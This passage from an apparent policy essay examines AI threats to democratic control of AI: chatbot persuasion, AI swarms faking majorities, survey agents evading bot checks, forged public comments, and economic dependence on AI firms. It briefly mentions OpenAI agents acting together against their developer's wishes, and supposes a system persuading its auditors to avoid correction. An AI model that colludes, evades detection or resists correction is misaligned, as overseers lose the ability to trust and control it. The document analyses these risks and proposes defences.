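Repeated conversations could also make up for some of the fading. If a voter had one every month, each added 3.9 points, and a third of the accumulated effect survived until the next, the total would level off at 5.85 points just after each conversation and 1.95 just before the next. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether effects build up this way. The possibility matters more for an assistant that people use every day than for a campaign's text messages.

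### Swarms and false majorities

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a *swarm* as a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards a shared goal but vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts often posted nearly identical messages at the same times, which made them easier to detect.

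Forged public opinion can also persuade real people. If a state legislature were considering an AI safety law, AI could run several hundred fake accounts in local online groups, posing as nurses, farmers and shop owners. Over several months, each account would conclude, in different words, that the law will eliminate jobs. A legislator's staff would see what looks like independent local opposition. Real residents would see it too, and might change their minds because people are often influenced by what others seem to believe.

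AI-run influence operations are so far mostly a forecast. The best-known earlier operation, by Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter in 2016, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its material. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. It doesn't remove the limit on attention, since real people still have to read the fake accounts' posts.

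### Survey answers without people

Politicians who distrust social media can turn to polls, but many polls rely on online panels. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded the checks researchers use to catch bots. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

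Estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys vary widely. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran the same survey on seven platforms and with 211 people in person. They looked for signs of AI agents, such as typing too regular for a human and following instructions in transparent text, which an agent can read but a person can't see. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, while the online share ranged from 6% at the research company Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

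A Prolific-funded study of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies found that fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The share was about 16% at Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and that outsiders couldn't check its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he overstates the danger, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Part of the difference may come from real people who paste in answers from a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question.

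Verasight's April poll found 57% support for significant AI regulation. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 8.6% of Verasight's 105 respondents failed. If 8.6% of the answers in the regulation poll were fake and all of them favoured regulation, support among the real voters would be (57 − 8.6) / (100 − 8.6), or about 53%. Fake answers on that scale couldn't have created the majority, but they could easily change who appears to be ahead in a close race.

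Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent whose designer knew all their tests, and it was never caught. They still find the result reassuring because the agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That would deter somebody who takes surveys for money, but a group trying to influence policy could afford several hundred fake answers at that price. The group would still have to enrol its agents on a panel unnoticed, which is harder on platforms that verify identities.

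Simulated polls can also mislead officials without any fraud. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans use Aaru, a company that builds groups of simulated voters out of AI agents and polls them. If the simulation relies on old data, it may miss a recent change in opinion, and politicians will adapt later than if they had asked real people. Real people are also harder to reach, because many fear that text messages with survey links are AI scams, according to FOX 13 News' *Political text messages*.

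### Letters that nobody wrote

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal *net neutrality* rules, which prevented internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced 8.5 million in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who had never agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

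The FCC repealed the rules that December, although a survey by the Program for Public Consultation found that more than four in five voters opposed the repeal. The fake comments probably didn't cause the decision, since the commission's majority had already made its position clear. But they made the millions of comments nearly useless as a measure of public opinion and gave officials an excuse to ignore the genuine ones.

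Earlier forged letters were produced without advanced AI, and their repetitive wording helped investigators, but language models can word each letter differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner later sent emails to about 7,000 US state legislators, some written by students and some by an early language model. Legislators answered the AI's emails almost as often as the students'.

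AI rules are particularly vulnerable to this kind of forgery. Few ordinary people write to an agency about the details of a safety test, so a few hundred convincing forged letters could look like a public outcry.

### Who would do it

Campaigns already use AI openly to persuade. The Wisconsin bot introduced itself as a virtual assistant, and KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes AI-generated advertisements on both sides of a Texas Senate primary, some without a disclosure. There is still no proof that these tools have changed an election result. Taylor won by too large a margin for her supporters' 10,000 conversations to explain.

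Governments have run covert operations before, and Russia's in 2016 is the best documented. Schroeder and colleagues also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles appear to be meant for the programs that collect text for training AI models. If the tactic works, a voter could get Russian propaganda from a chatbot made by an American company.

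AI companies have the most direct interest in public opinion about AI, and they control the chatbots that people consult. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models express political positions, which can vary by topic, and that these positions influence users. A company could therefore affect opinion without meaning to. There is no public evidence that a leading developer has made its chatbot argue against AI regulation. Outsiders could catch a crude attempt by asking the same questions many times, but a slight bias that appeared only in long private conversations would be harder to detect.

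There is least evidence of AI systems persuading people for the systems' own ends. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together in ways their developer didn't want, but they weren't trying to influence voters. A system acting to avoid correction would have little reason to start with the electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets. There are few of them and they deal with the systems every day, so a system would have little of the difficulty reaching them that political campaigns have reaching voters.

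### Why opinion turned against AI anyway

Americans became more hostile to AI in 2026 while hundreds of millions of people around the world were using chatbots every week. In a May survey by Siena University and The New York Times, 16% of registered voters called AI mostly good and 35% mostly bad, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. If AI systems could easily control public opinion, we would expect opinion of AI to be more favorable.

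Perhaps nobody has tried to use chatbots to make the public less hostile to AI. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to defend the industry, whereas the models in the experiments were instructed to persuade. Opinion might also have become even more hostile without chatbots, which no poll can test. And it may be enough for a company to convince people that a particular bill is badly written, or that the issue matters less than the price of petrol, even if they still dislike AI.

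These replies show that the trend doesn't rule out future manipulation, but they aren't evidence that any has happened. The simplest explanation for the trend is that people trusted what they saw for themselves, such as a data centre near their home or fewer jobs for graduates, more than anything a chatbot told them. Persuasion is likely to be more dangerous on questions people can't check for themselves, such as the quality of a model's safety tests.

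### Defences

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants read a short warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. The warning gave them some protection. In one experiment, another group also learned the motives of the specific chatbot they would talk to.

Distrust of AI can protect voters from propaganda, but it can also make them less likely to accept corrections. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased.

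Current laws cover only part of the problem. According to KSL, 29 states ban political deepfakes or require labels on them, but these laws don't affect how chatbots describe candidates. Javaid reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. This lets voters end the conversation, but it may not protect those who continue. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. Their own results suggest limiting how much a campaign's bot can write at once, since people were as persuasive as the bot only under that limit.

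To counter swarms, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search continuously for suspicious coordination and let outsiders audit the results. Detection would be based on how accounts behave, not on whether their posts are true. Platforms earn money from activity, including fake activity, so the researchers suggest cutting off platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. They also warn that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes.

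Officials can guard against forged opinion by relying on evidence that is hard to fake. Pollsters can recruit by post and check identities, and agencies can confirm that commenters exist. Both measures cost money, and identity checks may discourage people who have reason to fear their employer or the government. Town meetings and election results are harder to forge, but town meetings attract unusually committed people and elections are years apart.

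### AI that informs voters

The same ability to supply facts quickly can help voters. Stanford University describes an AI voter guide that drew its answers from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and was tested in an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Users reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. Macdonald (2026) reports that a chatbot in a Canadian study improved people's understanding of party positions, by about four percentage points on issues they hadn't named as a main concern, but had little effect on how they intended to vote.

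General chatbots are less dependable. Matt Lusty, a Utah campaign consultant, told KSL that in 2024 ChatGPT recommended a candidate to him because of an endorsement Trump had never given.

A reliable AI assistant could also make AI policy easier to follow. A voter could ask whether safety testing had become stricter since the last election and get an answer in seconds. But many voters would be asking a product made by one of the companies that the policy is meant to control.

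## Economic dependence on AI and the weakening of the vote

Voters could resist every attempt at persuasion and elect people who promise strict AI rules, yet still not get those rules because the economic cost would be too high for the government. Governments may come to depend on AI companies' investment, as the United States already does to some extent. They may also stop depending on their citizens' work, taxes and military service, though this is still mostly a forecast. In both cases elections would continue but have less effect.

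### Why governments need their citizens

The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, the systems can drift away from what people want, and voting loses some of its force too.
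4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The damage spreads. A company that grows rich from AI can use the money to change the law in its favour, and then grow richer.
6. If the drift goes far enough everywhere, people permanently lose their influence and may struggle even to feed themselves.

A government that relies on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools. It also can't treat the population too badly, because its soldiers and police come from that population and may refuse orders. Officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply the law. AI could replace all of these people without a rebellion by AI or a planned takeover, since governments would adopt it to save money and keep up with rival states. Citizens would still vote, but the ministers they elected might ask AI systems which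 laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

Sharing AI profits with the public would solve only part of the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, but the state would no longer need them for revenue.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after people who make them money or can threaten their hold on power, so once AI makes the money, a state gains little by educating people or supporting them when they lose their jobs. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies.

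Both arguments concern a future in which AI can do almost any job more cheaply than a person. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In their essay on the social contract, Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist economic incentives, but they think the incentives usually prevail in the long run, based mainly on the history of countries rich in natural resources.

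### What oil did to democracy

A *rentier state* gets much of its income from a resource such as oil, so it needs less from taxpayers. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more authoritarian, inside and outside the Middle East. It found at least limited support for three explanations. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and it makes a country richer without the changes in education and work that usually encourage democracy.

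Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the 19th century, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their resource income grew. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil should weaken democracy only if the government receives the money. Foreign companies kept much of it until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil. For the years since then, Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth held democracy back.

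If they are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. Those profits go mainly to private companies, many of them American. A government in another country could therefore lose its workers' taxes without gaining income from AI, which would leave it poorer but still dependent on its citizens.

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, and has saved more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person. But they quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with capable, honest officials when it found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not, which is encouraging for today's democracies.

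However, oil replaced only some of Norwegians' taxes, and Norwegians still did most of the country's work and served in its army. Norway therefore can't show what happens when a state doesn't need its citizens' taxes, labor or military service. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar are closer to that case, because foreigners do roughly nine-tenths of the work there. Emirati and Qatari citizens live well but have never been able to vote their rulers out, so these countries don't show that an existing democracy would end up the same way.

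People without power may also live badly. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut deaths among young children from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while Equatorial Guinea's infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine quote the comparison and worry that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would remove that fear.

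### The structural power of business

Companies can influence a government that still depends on its citizens. The *structural power of business* is the influence firms have, even without lobbying, because governments need their investment. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). According to Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom argued that no government can be indifferent to jobs, prices and growth, yet private companies make many of the decisions that determine them.

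Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a poor state in eastern Germany. Tesla had invested about five billion euros and planned to start with 12,000 workers, while Brandenburg's economy produced about 74 billion euros a year. State ministers worked on changing zoning plans, granting permits and moving a railway station two kilometres. Other German states also wanted the factory, so Brandenburg's ministers had a reason to help Tesla even if it made no threats.

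Structural power works partly through elections. Ministers fear a fall in investment because voters punish governments for unemployment. Someone who wants stricter AI rules may still vote against the government that passed them if the economy then shrinks. A government that backs down from such rules for this reason is still responding to voters, who usually care more about jobs and prices than about AI.

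This doesn't mean that governments can't tax capital. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, built a formal model to test that claim and found it false, provided the government designs its taxes well. The following invented numbers show how such a tax can work. A company invests $100 and gets back $110 a year later. The government introduces a 40% tax on profits but lets companies deduct everything they invest. The investment now costs the company $60, because it saves $40 in tax, and returns $66 after tax. The return is still 10%, so the company has the same reason to invest as before. Norway's special tax on oil profits now works on this principle. Together with the ordinary company tax, it takes 78%, and oil companies still invest there. (Oil can't move to another country, though, and a new data centre can.)

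But if the tax starts next year, a company that invests today pays the full $100, because there is no tax to save yet, and still gets back only $66. It therefore does better to wait. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that a policy can reduce investment while people expect it, even if it would be harmless once in force.

The slowness of elections therefore increases the economic harm from reform. If a party wins on a promise in November 2026 but can't pass the law until 2029, companies have more than two years to hold back investment, and the government may face a downturn before voters see any benefit. With limits on data centres, developers may instead rush to build before the limit begins, since they can often finish projects they have already started. Voters who wanted fewer data centres could then get more of them.

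According to *The Structural Power of Business*, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Lindblom's critics, including David Vogel, thought he relied too much on structure. Business also often loses political fights, and Culpepper's *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) says older theories struggled to explain this. Fairfield's *Structural power in comparative political economy* (2015) argues that elections, and above all popular mobilisation, can counteract business power. Her case is Chile, which raised company taxes in 2014 after years of student protests.

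### Five kinds of dependence

AI has become a large part of the US economy. The conservative site Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) puts its share at about 3.6% and investment in 2026 at almost $1 trillion. Nam's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, with AI as a big driver. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's role, because the category is broader than AI and the country imports much of the equipment.

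Growth depends on how fast investment rises as well as on its level. If AI investment were 3% of the economy and rose by half in a year, it would add 1.5 percentage points to growth, ignoring imports. If a new rule held investment flat instead, those 1.5 points would disappear even though companies were spending as much as before. A government that wanted to slow AI would have to accept this loss or find other work for the builders and engineers whom the extra investment would have employed.

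**Savings.** AI-related shares produced as much as 75% of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from October 2022 to October 2026, according to Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat (2026). Many Americans own these shares through pension funds and retirement accounts. Economists often estimate that people spend a few cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, a $2 trillion loss would cut spending by $60 billion, or about 0.2% of the economy. The economy could absorb that, but the political damage could be much greater, because wealthier people own most of the shares and people close to retirement vote in large numbers.

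In the 2025 fiscal year, income and payroll taxes on individuals supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax supplied less than a tenth. The United States is therefore far from being a rentier state. But some of the individual income tax comes from AI workers' pay and gains on AI shares, so an AI crash would reduce it. California is especially exposed because it relies heavily on taxing its richest residents.

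**Public services.** US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, over twice as many as a year before. How long an agency would need to replace these systems is a better measure of its dependence than how many it uses. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of AI, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. But replacing one company's AI with another's is easier than going back to human staff. If a benefits office has dismissed its caseworkers and then switches off its AI, payments will be late until the office hires and trains new ones.

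**Skills.** Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before the clinics introduced AI. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the drop. If doctors do lose skills this quickly, a hospital may depend more on AI each year even if the AI doesn't improve. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so a shortage of skilled people may begin before the AI can do the work. A government could need ten years or more to train new specialists.

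A fall in investment or share prices does immediate harm and is widely reported, but markets can recover within a few years. Lost skills are much harder to notice and take longer to restore. Voters and officials may therefore worry most about the kinds of dependence that are easiest to reverse.

### The market fall of 5 November 2026

Politicians faced a small test of this pressure from investors two days after the midterms. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.56%, its steepest drop in 19 months, according to *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026). Nam puts the loss at more than $2 trillion, while HeadTopics' *US tech stocks plunge as midterm wins for AI critics spark sell-off* gives $3.2 trillion for the whole US market.

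IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (2026) points out that governments had not introduced any new restrictions. Investors were therefore reacting to what they expected, which fits Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, although share prices are not the same as investment. Analysts mostly expected Democrats to slow data centre construction without stopping it.

Fear of regulation can't be the whole explanation. Shares had risen on Wednesday, when investors already knew that Democrats had won Congress. Investors had also doubted for months that AI spending would pay off soon, and share prices were at their highest relative to long-run profits since 2000. Weak results from the chipmaker Qualcomm contributed to the fall. Tesla and SpaceX fell particularly sharply, partly because investors thought Democrats might investigate Elon Musk.

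High prices also make shares sensitive to small changes in expectations. In a standard formula, a share is worth D/(*r* − *g*), where D is next year's payout to shareholders, *r* is the return they require and *g* is the long-run growth of payouts. If *r* is 8% and *g* is 6%, the share is worth 50 times D, and lowering *g* to 5.9% cuts its value by almost 5%. For a slower-growing company, with *g* at 3%, the same 0.1-point drop cuts the value by only about 2%. So the size of the fall doesn't show that investors expected drastic rules.

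Comparing companies would help separate the two explanations. Limits on construction should hurt firms that need new data centres and help those that own finished ones, while doubts about AI's profits should hurt both.

The rest of November is harder to interpret because of the scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board, according to Lau and colleagues. Townhall attributes a loss of $500 billion to the scandal. Technology shares rebounded on 23 November, after the Nasdaq's worst week since 2020.

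Several of AI's critics in Congress did not soften their position. About two weeks after the fall, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote that no AI company was too big to fail. Bernie Sanders told the companies that they would not be bailed out, "period". Trump didn't mention the fall at his only public appearance that day.

Politicians have given way to markets before. On 29 September 2008, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the banks, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9%. Four days later, the House passed a revised version. In April 2025, a week after Trump announced large tariffs and markets plunged, he suspended most of them for 90 days. In both cases, the politicians could relieve the pressure by changing a decision they had just made. In November 2026, the election winners had not taken office and had no rule to withdraw. A market fall during a vote on an AI law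 in 2027 would be a much better test of whether politicians give way to markets on AI.

### The resolution against a bailout

Some Democrats had tried to commit themselves to opposing a bailout before the election. On 29 October, Casar and Maxine Waters of California, with 11 other House Democrats, introduced H.Res. 1642 (Manríquez, 2026, *‘Let Them Fail’*), which opposes rescuing AI companies or the financial institutions exposed to them. The resolution rejects emergency lending, injections of public money and large payouts to departing executives, and calls for help for workers and retirees instead. Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate.

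*Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) notes that the House measure is not binding. Even a binding promise not to bail out AI companies would be hard to keep, because a later Congress could repeal it in a crisis. But if lenders believed the promise, they would charge AI companies more for loans, and the industry would grow more slowly even before any safety law passed. Less borrowing would also make a crash less damaging and the promise easier to keep.

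A firm rule against bailouts would deprive the government of leverage over AI developers, because a company that needs public money has to accept the government's terms. In 2009 the US government took about 60% of General Motors in return for saving it. If an AI developer were close to collapse, Congress could demand safety audits or part ownership as a condition of rescue.

The parties might agree. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), an opinion piece, urges Republicans to support the same principle. It also criticises OpenAI's offer to give the government a 5% stake, because a government that owns part of a company has a reason to keep it in business.

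### Why votes may keep their force

Voters keep their legal power when the economy changes. A legislature can still tax a company, break it up or close its data centres. Retired people are good evidence that votes can influence policy without economic leverage. Most no longer work and none will be drafted into the army, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. In May 1981, the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for people who retire early. Eight days later, the Senate voted 96–0 for a resolution against sharp cuts.

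But retired people have relatives who work, and most workers expect to need a pension one day. Retired people also live in a state that still depends on human taxpayers and police. If nobody's work were needed, all voters would be like pensioners, but with no workers to back them. The example shows that groups can keep their influence after they stop working, but it doesn't show that a whole population can.

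People who lose their jobs to AI might also pay more attention to politics. That would raise AI's salience, and low salience has been one of the main weaknesses of public pressure so far. But their anger may not lead to AI rules. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right, whose campaigns have mostly been about immigration.

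States could also own AI or tax it heavily, as Norway does with oil. This would address the fear that governments will be too poor to act, but not the fear that they will stop needing people, and it might make that problem worse by giving the government its own income from AI. A fund that pays citizens directly would leave officials in control of less of the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, and politicians who cut the payment have faced angry voters, but the legislature still sets its size.

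Depending on a technology is different from depending on the companies that currently own it. Britain nationalised its electricity industry in 1948 and began privatising it in 1990, and people had electricity under both arrangements. A government that can switch suppliers or run an openly available model itself has much less to fear from any one developer. This is a good reply to worries about structural power but a weak one to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because AI could replace human workers whoever owned it.

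### Signs that votes are losing force

Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and Drago and Laine would treat a shift towards the revenue mix of Saudi Arabia, where oil provides 75%, as a sign of the intelligence curse. But Norway's budget would also meet this criterion, so the measure shows only that a government could ignore its citizens.

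*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking AI's part in policing, courts and lawmaking. It also proposes tracking labour's share of the economy, which has stayed around 60% in the United States for more than a century. A lasting fall in that share would be an early warning, though it could also have other causes, such as weaker trade unions.

Political scientists could test for the effect directly by measuring how strongly policy follows public opinion, which is β in the thermostatic model. If β fell in states that came to rely on AI companies but not in others, and voters cared about the issue as much as before, dependence would be a likely cause. This method is slow, since a reliable estimate could require a decade or more of data.

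Individual decisions provide faster but less certain evidence. If Hinojosa drops her plan for a moratorium on data centres in Texas because developers threaten to leave, that is structural power, whereas the Republican state senate blocking it would be ordinary politics. At the federal level, a clearer warning would come if voters elected a president and a large enough majority in Congress to pass strict AI laws, and the laws still failed because the economy couldn't bear the cost, even though nobody in office had changed their mind about the danger.

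## Public opinion in states without free elections

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI systems, and nobody in China can vote the Communist Party out of office. The public therefore can't select new leaders, but the existing ones can still adapt their policies to public opinion. The party has sometimes dropped a policy within days of a protest. It has also ignored public anger for long periods when it had no reason of its own to act.

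### Why unelected rulers watch opinion

Rulers who can't lose an election can still lose power in an uprising, so they have reason to respond to complaints, which are easier to deal with than crowds. Complaints also inform rulers of failures that local officials have good reason to hide. Where there is no free press or opposition party, a villager's complaint may be the first sign that a factory is poisoning the water. The Chinese Communist Party also justifies its rule partly by its results, such as economic growth and public order. An obvious failure therefore reflects badly on the political system as well as the party, whereas voters in a democracy can blame the governing party and keep the system.

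Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what makes Chinese officials respond. They posted a request for help getting Dibao, a minimum income payment, on the online forums of 2,103 county governments. The supposed writer and his wife had both lost their jobs. About a quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this request. The others received it with one of three additions.

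| Added to the request | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% |
| A hint that people in the same situation might act together | about 42% | about 31% |
| A warning that he would report the problem to higher officials | about 40% | about 26% |
| A claim to be a loyal, long-standing party member | about 36% | about 25% |

Officials responded to the risk of protest and to the risk of trouble with their superiors. The gains from claiming party loyalty were small enough to be due to chance, as was the increase in public replies from threatening to tell higher officials.

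The effects were modest, and more than half of the counties didn't answer even when the writer hinted at collective action. The outcome was modest too, since any reply written by a person counted, including a request for more details. The payment already existed, so the experiment can't show that a similar threat would produce a new law.

### What the censors remove

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors deleted about 13% of the posts. In the cases where the researchers tracked timing closely, most deletions came within a day.

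The researchers found 87 bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. They compared the share of posts deleted during each burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. For events that might bring people together, such as a riot or the arrest of a well-known activist, the share rose by 27 percentage points on average. For government policies and other news, it fell slightly. Harsh criticism of the state or its leaders didn't make deletion more likely.

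After the Fukushima disaster, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a rumour that its iodine would protect them from radiation. Censors heavily suppressed the rumour, although it had nothing to do with the government. They also removed local posts praising an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported, probably because he had a record of organising people.

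On this evidence, a Chinese citizen in 2011 could complain that an algorithm was unfair but couldn't safely invite others to gather outside the company's office. The government learned what people disliked and made it harder for them to act on it together. However, the study couldn't measure arrests, blocked keywords or posts that people were too frightened to write. Its data also predate Xi Jinping's leadership of the party, which began in November 2012, and he has tightened controls since. *Dilemma of Criticism* describes a rival account in which censors mainly ban news that threatens the party's legitimacy.

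### Retreats under pressure

On 4 July 2013, officials in Heshan, part of the city of Jiangmen in southern China, announced plans for a uranium-processing plant, according to The Economic Times (2013). The project would have cost 37 billion yuan ($6 billion). DW's *No to uranium-enrichment plant* (2013) reports that hundreds of people marched against it on 12 July and that the city dropped it the next day. Protesters didn't trust the cancellation, and hundreds returned on 14 July to demand it in writing, according to Global Voices' *Protests Crush Nuclear Complex Plans in Southern China* (2013).

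Public opinion clearly led policy in this case, since little else could have changed in nine days. But the concession covered only one site, and people online immediately wondered which city would get the plant instead. They had reason to wonder, because after protests in Xiamen in 2007, the authorities moved a planned chemical plant to another part of the same province, where it later exploded. China has also kept building nuclear reactors.

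The end of zero-COVID, the policy of suppressing every outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns, is much harder to interpret. On 24 November 2022 a fire killed ten people in a residential compound in Urumqi that was allegedly under lockdown, though the authorities denied that it was, according to the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*. That weekend people protested in several major cities, many holding up blank sheets of paper. The government formally abandoned the policy on 8 December, 12 days after the protests began.

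Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, considers the protests a secondary cause of the policy's end. Omicron was spreading despite the restrictions, local governments were running short of money, and Xi no longer had to avoid an embarrassing reversal before the October party congress, which had given him a third term. The leadership had already relaxed some rules on 10 November. On 27 November, the party's newspaper promised in a front-page commentary to maintain zero-COVID "unswervingly", but its front-page commentary the next day, under the same pen name, didn't mention the policy. Pei infers that Xi held an unannounced emergency meeting in between, and that the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one.

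The Diplomat (2023) suggests that the government may simply have been waiting for a good moment. Asia Society's *One Year on From “White Paper” Protests, Disillusionment With China’s Government Persists* gives the protesters more credit and mentions hundreds of smaller protests after June 2022.

Those smaller protests hadn't ended the policy before the congress, so public anger probably affected the date of the change more than its direction. The speed of the change also did harm, because local officials hadn't stocked up on fever medicine or vaccinated more old people. Preparing for an exit could have looked disloyal. Pei cites academic models that estimate between 1 million and 1.5 million deaths in the following two months.

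Russia, where elections are held but aren't free, is a milder example. In June 2018 the government proposed raising the pension age from 55 to 63 for women and from 60 to 65 for men. President Putin's approval rating fell by more than ten points and people protested in many cities. In August he lowered the proposed age for women to 60 but kept it at 65 for men.

### Delivery riders and their algorithms

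In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of the algorithms that set delivery riders' deadlines. Riders were speeding and running red lights to avoid fines, and some routes sent them against traffic. The article was viewed 3.16 million times through the original link on the social network Weibo within two months, according to Chuang (2020). Meituan, one of the two dominant delivery companies, apologised the day after publication and gave riders eight more minutes per delivery (Caixin Global, 2020).

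Official rules took longer. In July 2021 seven government bodies told the companies to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to judge riders. Broader rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, almost 18 months after the article. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives the text in English. Article 20 requires companies to protect workers' pay and rest when an algorithm assigns their work, but the rules set no penalty of their own for violating that article.

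Sheehan and Du (2022) argue in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* that journalists, academics and public anger helped shape the rules. They report that both delivery companies told the regulator how they had lengthened delivery times, and that an employee at one company confirmed that changing the algorithm had become a top engineering priority.

But the government was already turning against large technology companies, and the article gave it a popular reason to act. Riders' protests had peaked two years earlier, with 57 recorded in 2018, according to Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants*, but no such rules followed. The police detained riders who tried to organise strikes. Public opinion seems to have got riders included in rules that the government wanted anyway.

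The same rules also reflect the party's fear of collective action. They require services with "social mobilization capabilities" to register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment.

### Faces and artificial companions

In 2019 a law lecturer, Guo Bing, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had begun requiring annual pass holders to scan their faces. He won a small payment and the deletion of his data, and the case drew wide attention. In 2021 China's highest court limited how businesses could use facial recognition. Since June 2025, national rules have generally stopped companies from making a face scan the only way to prove identity when another method would work.

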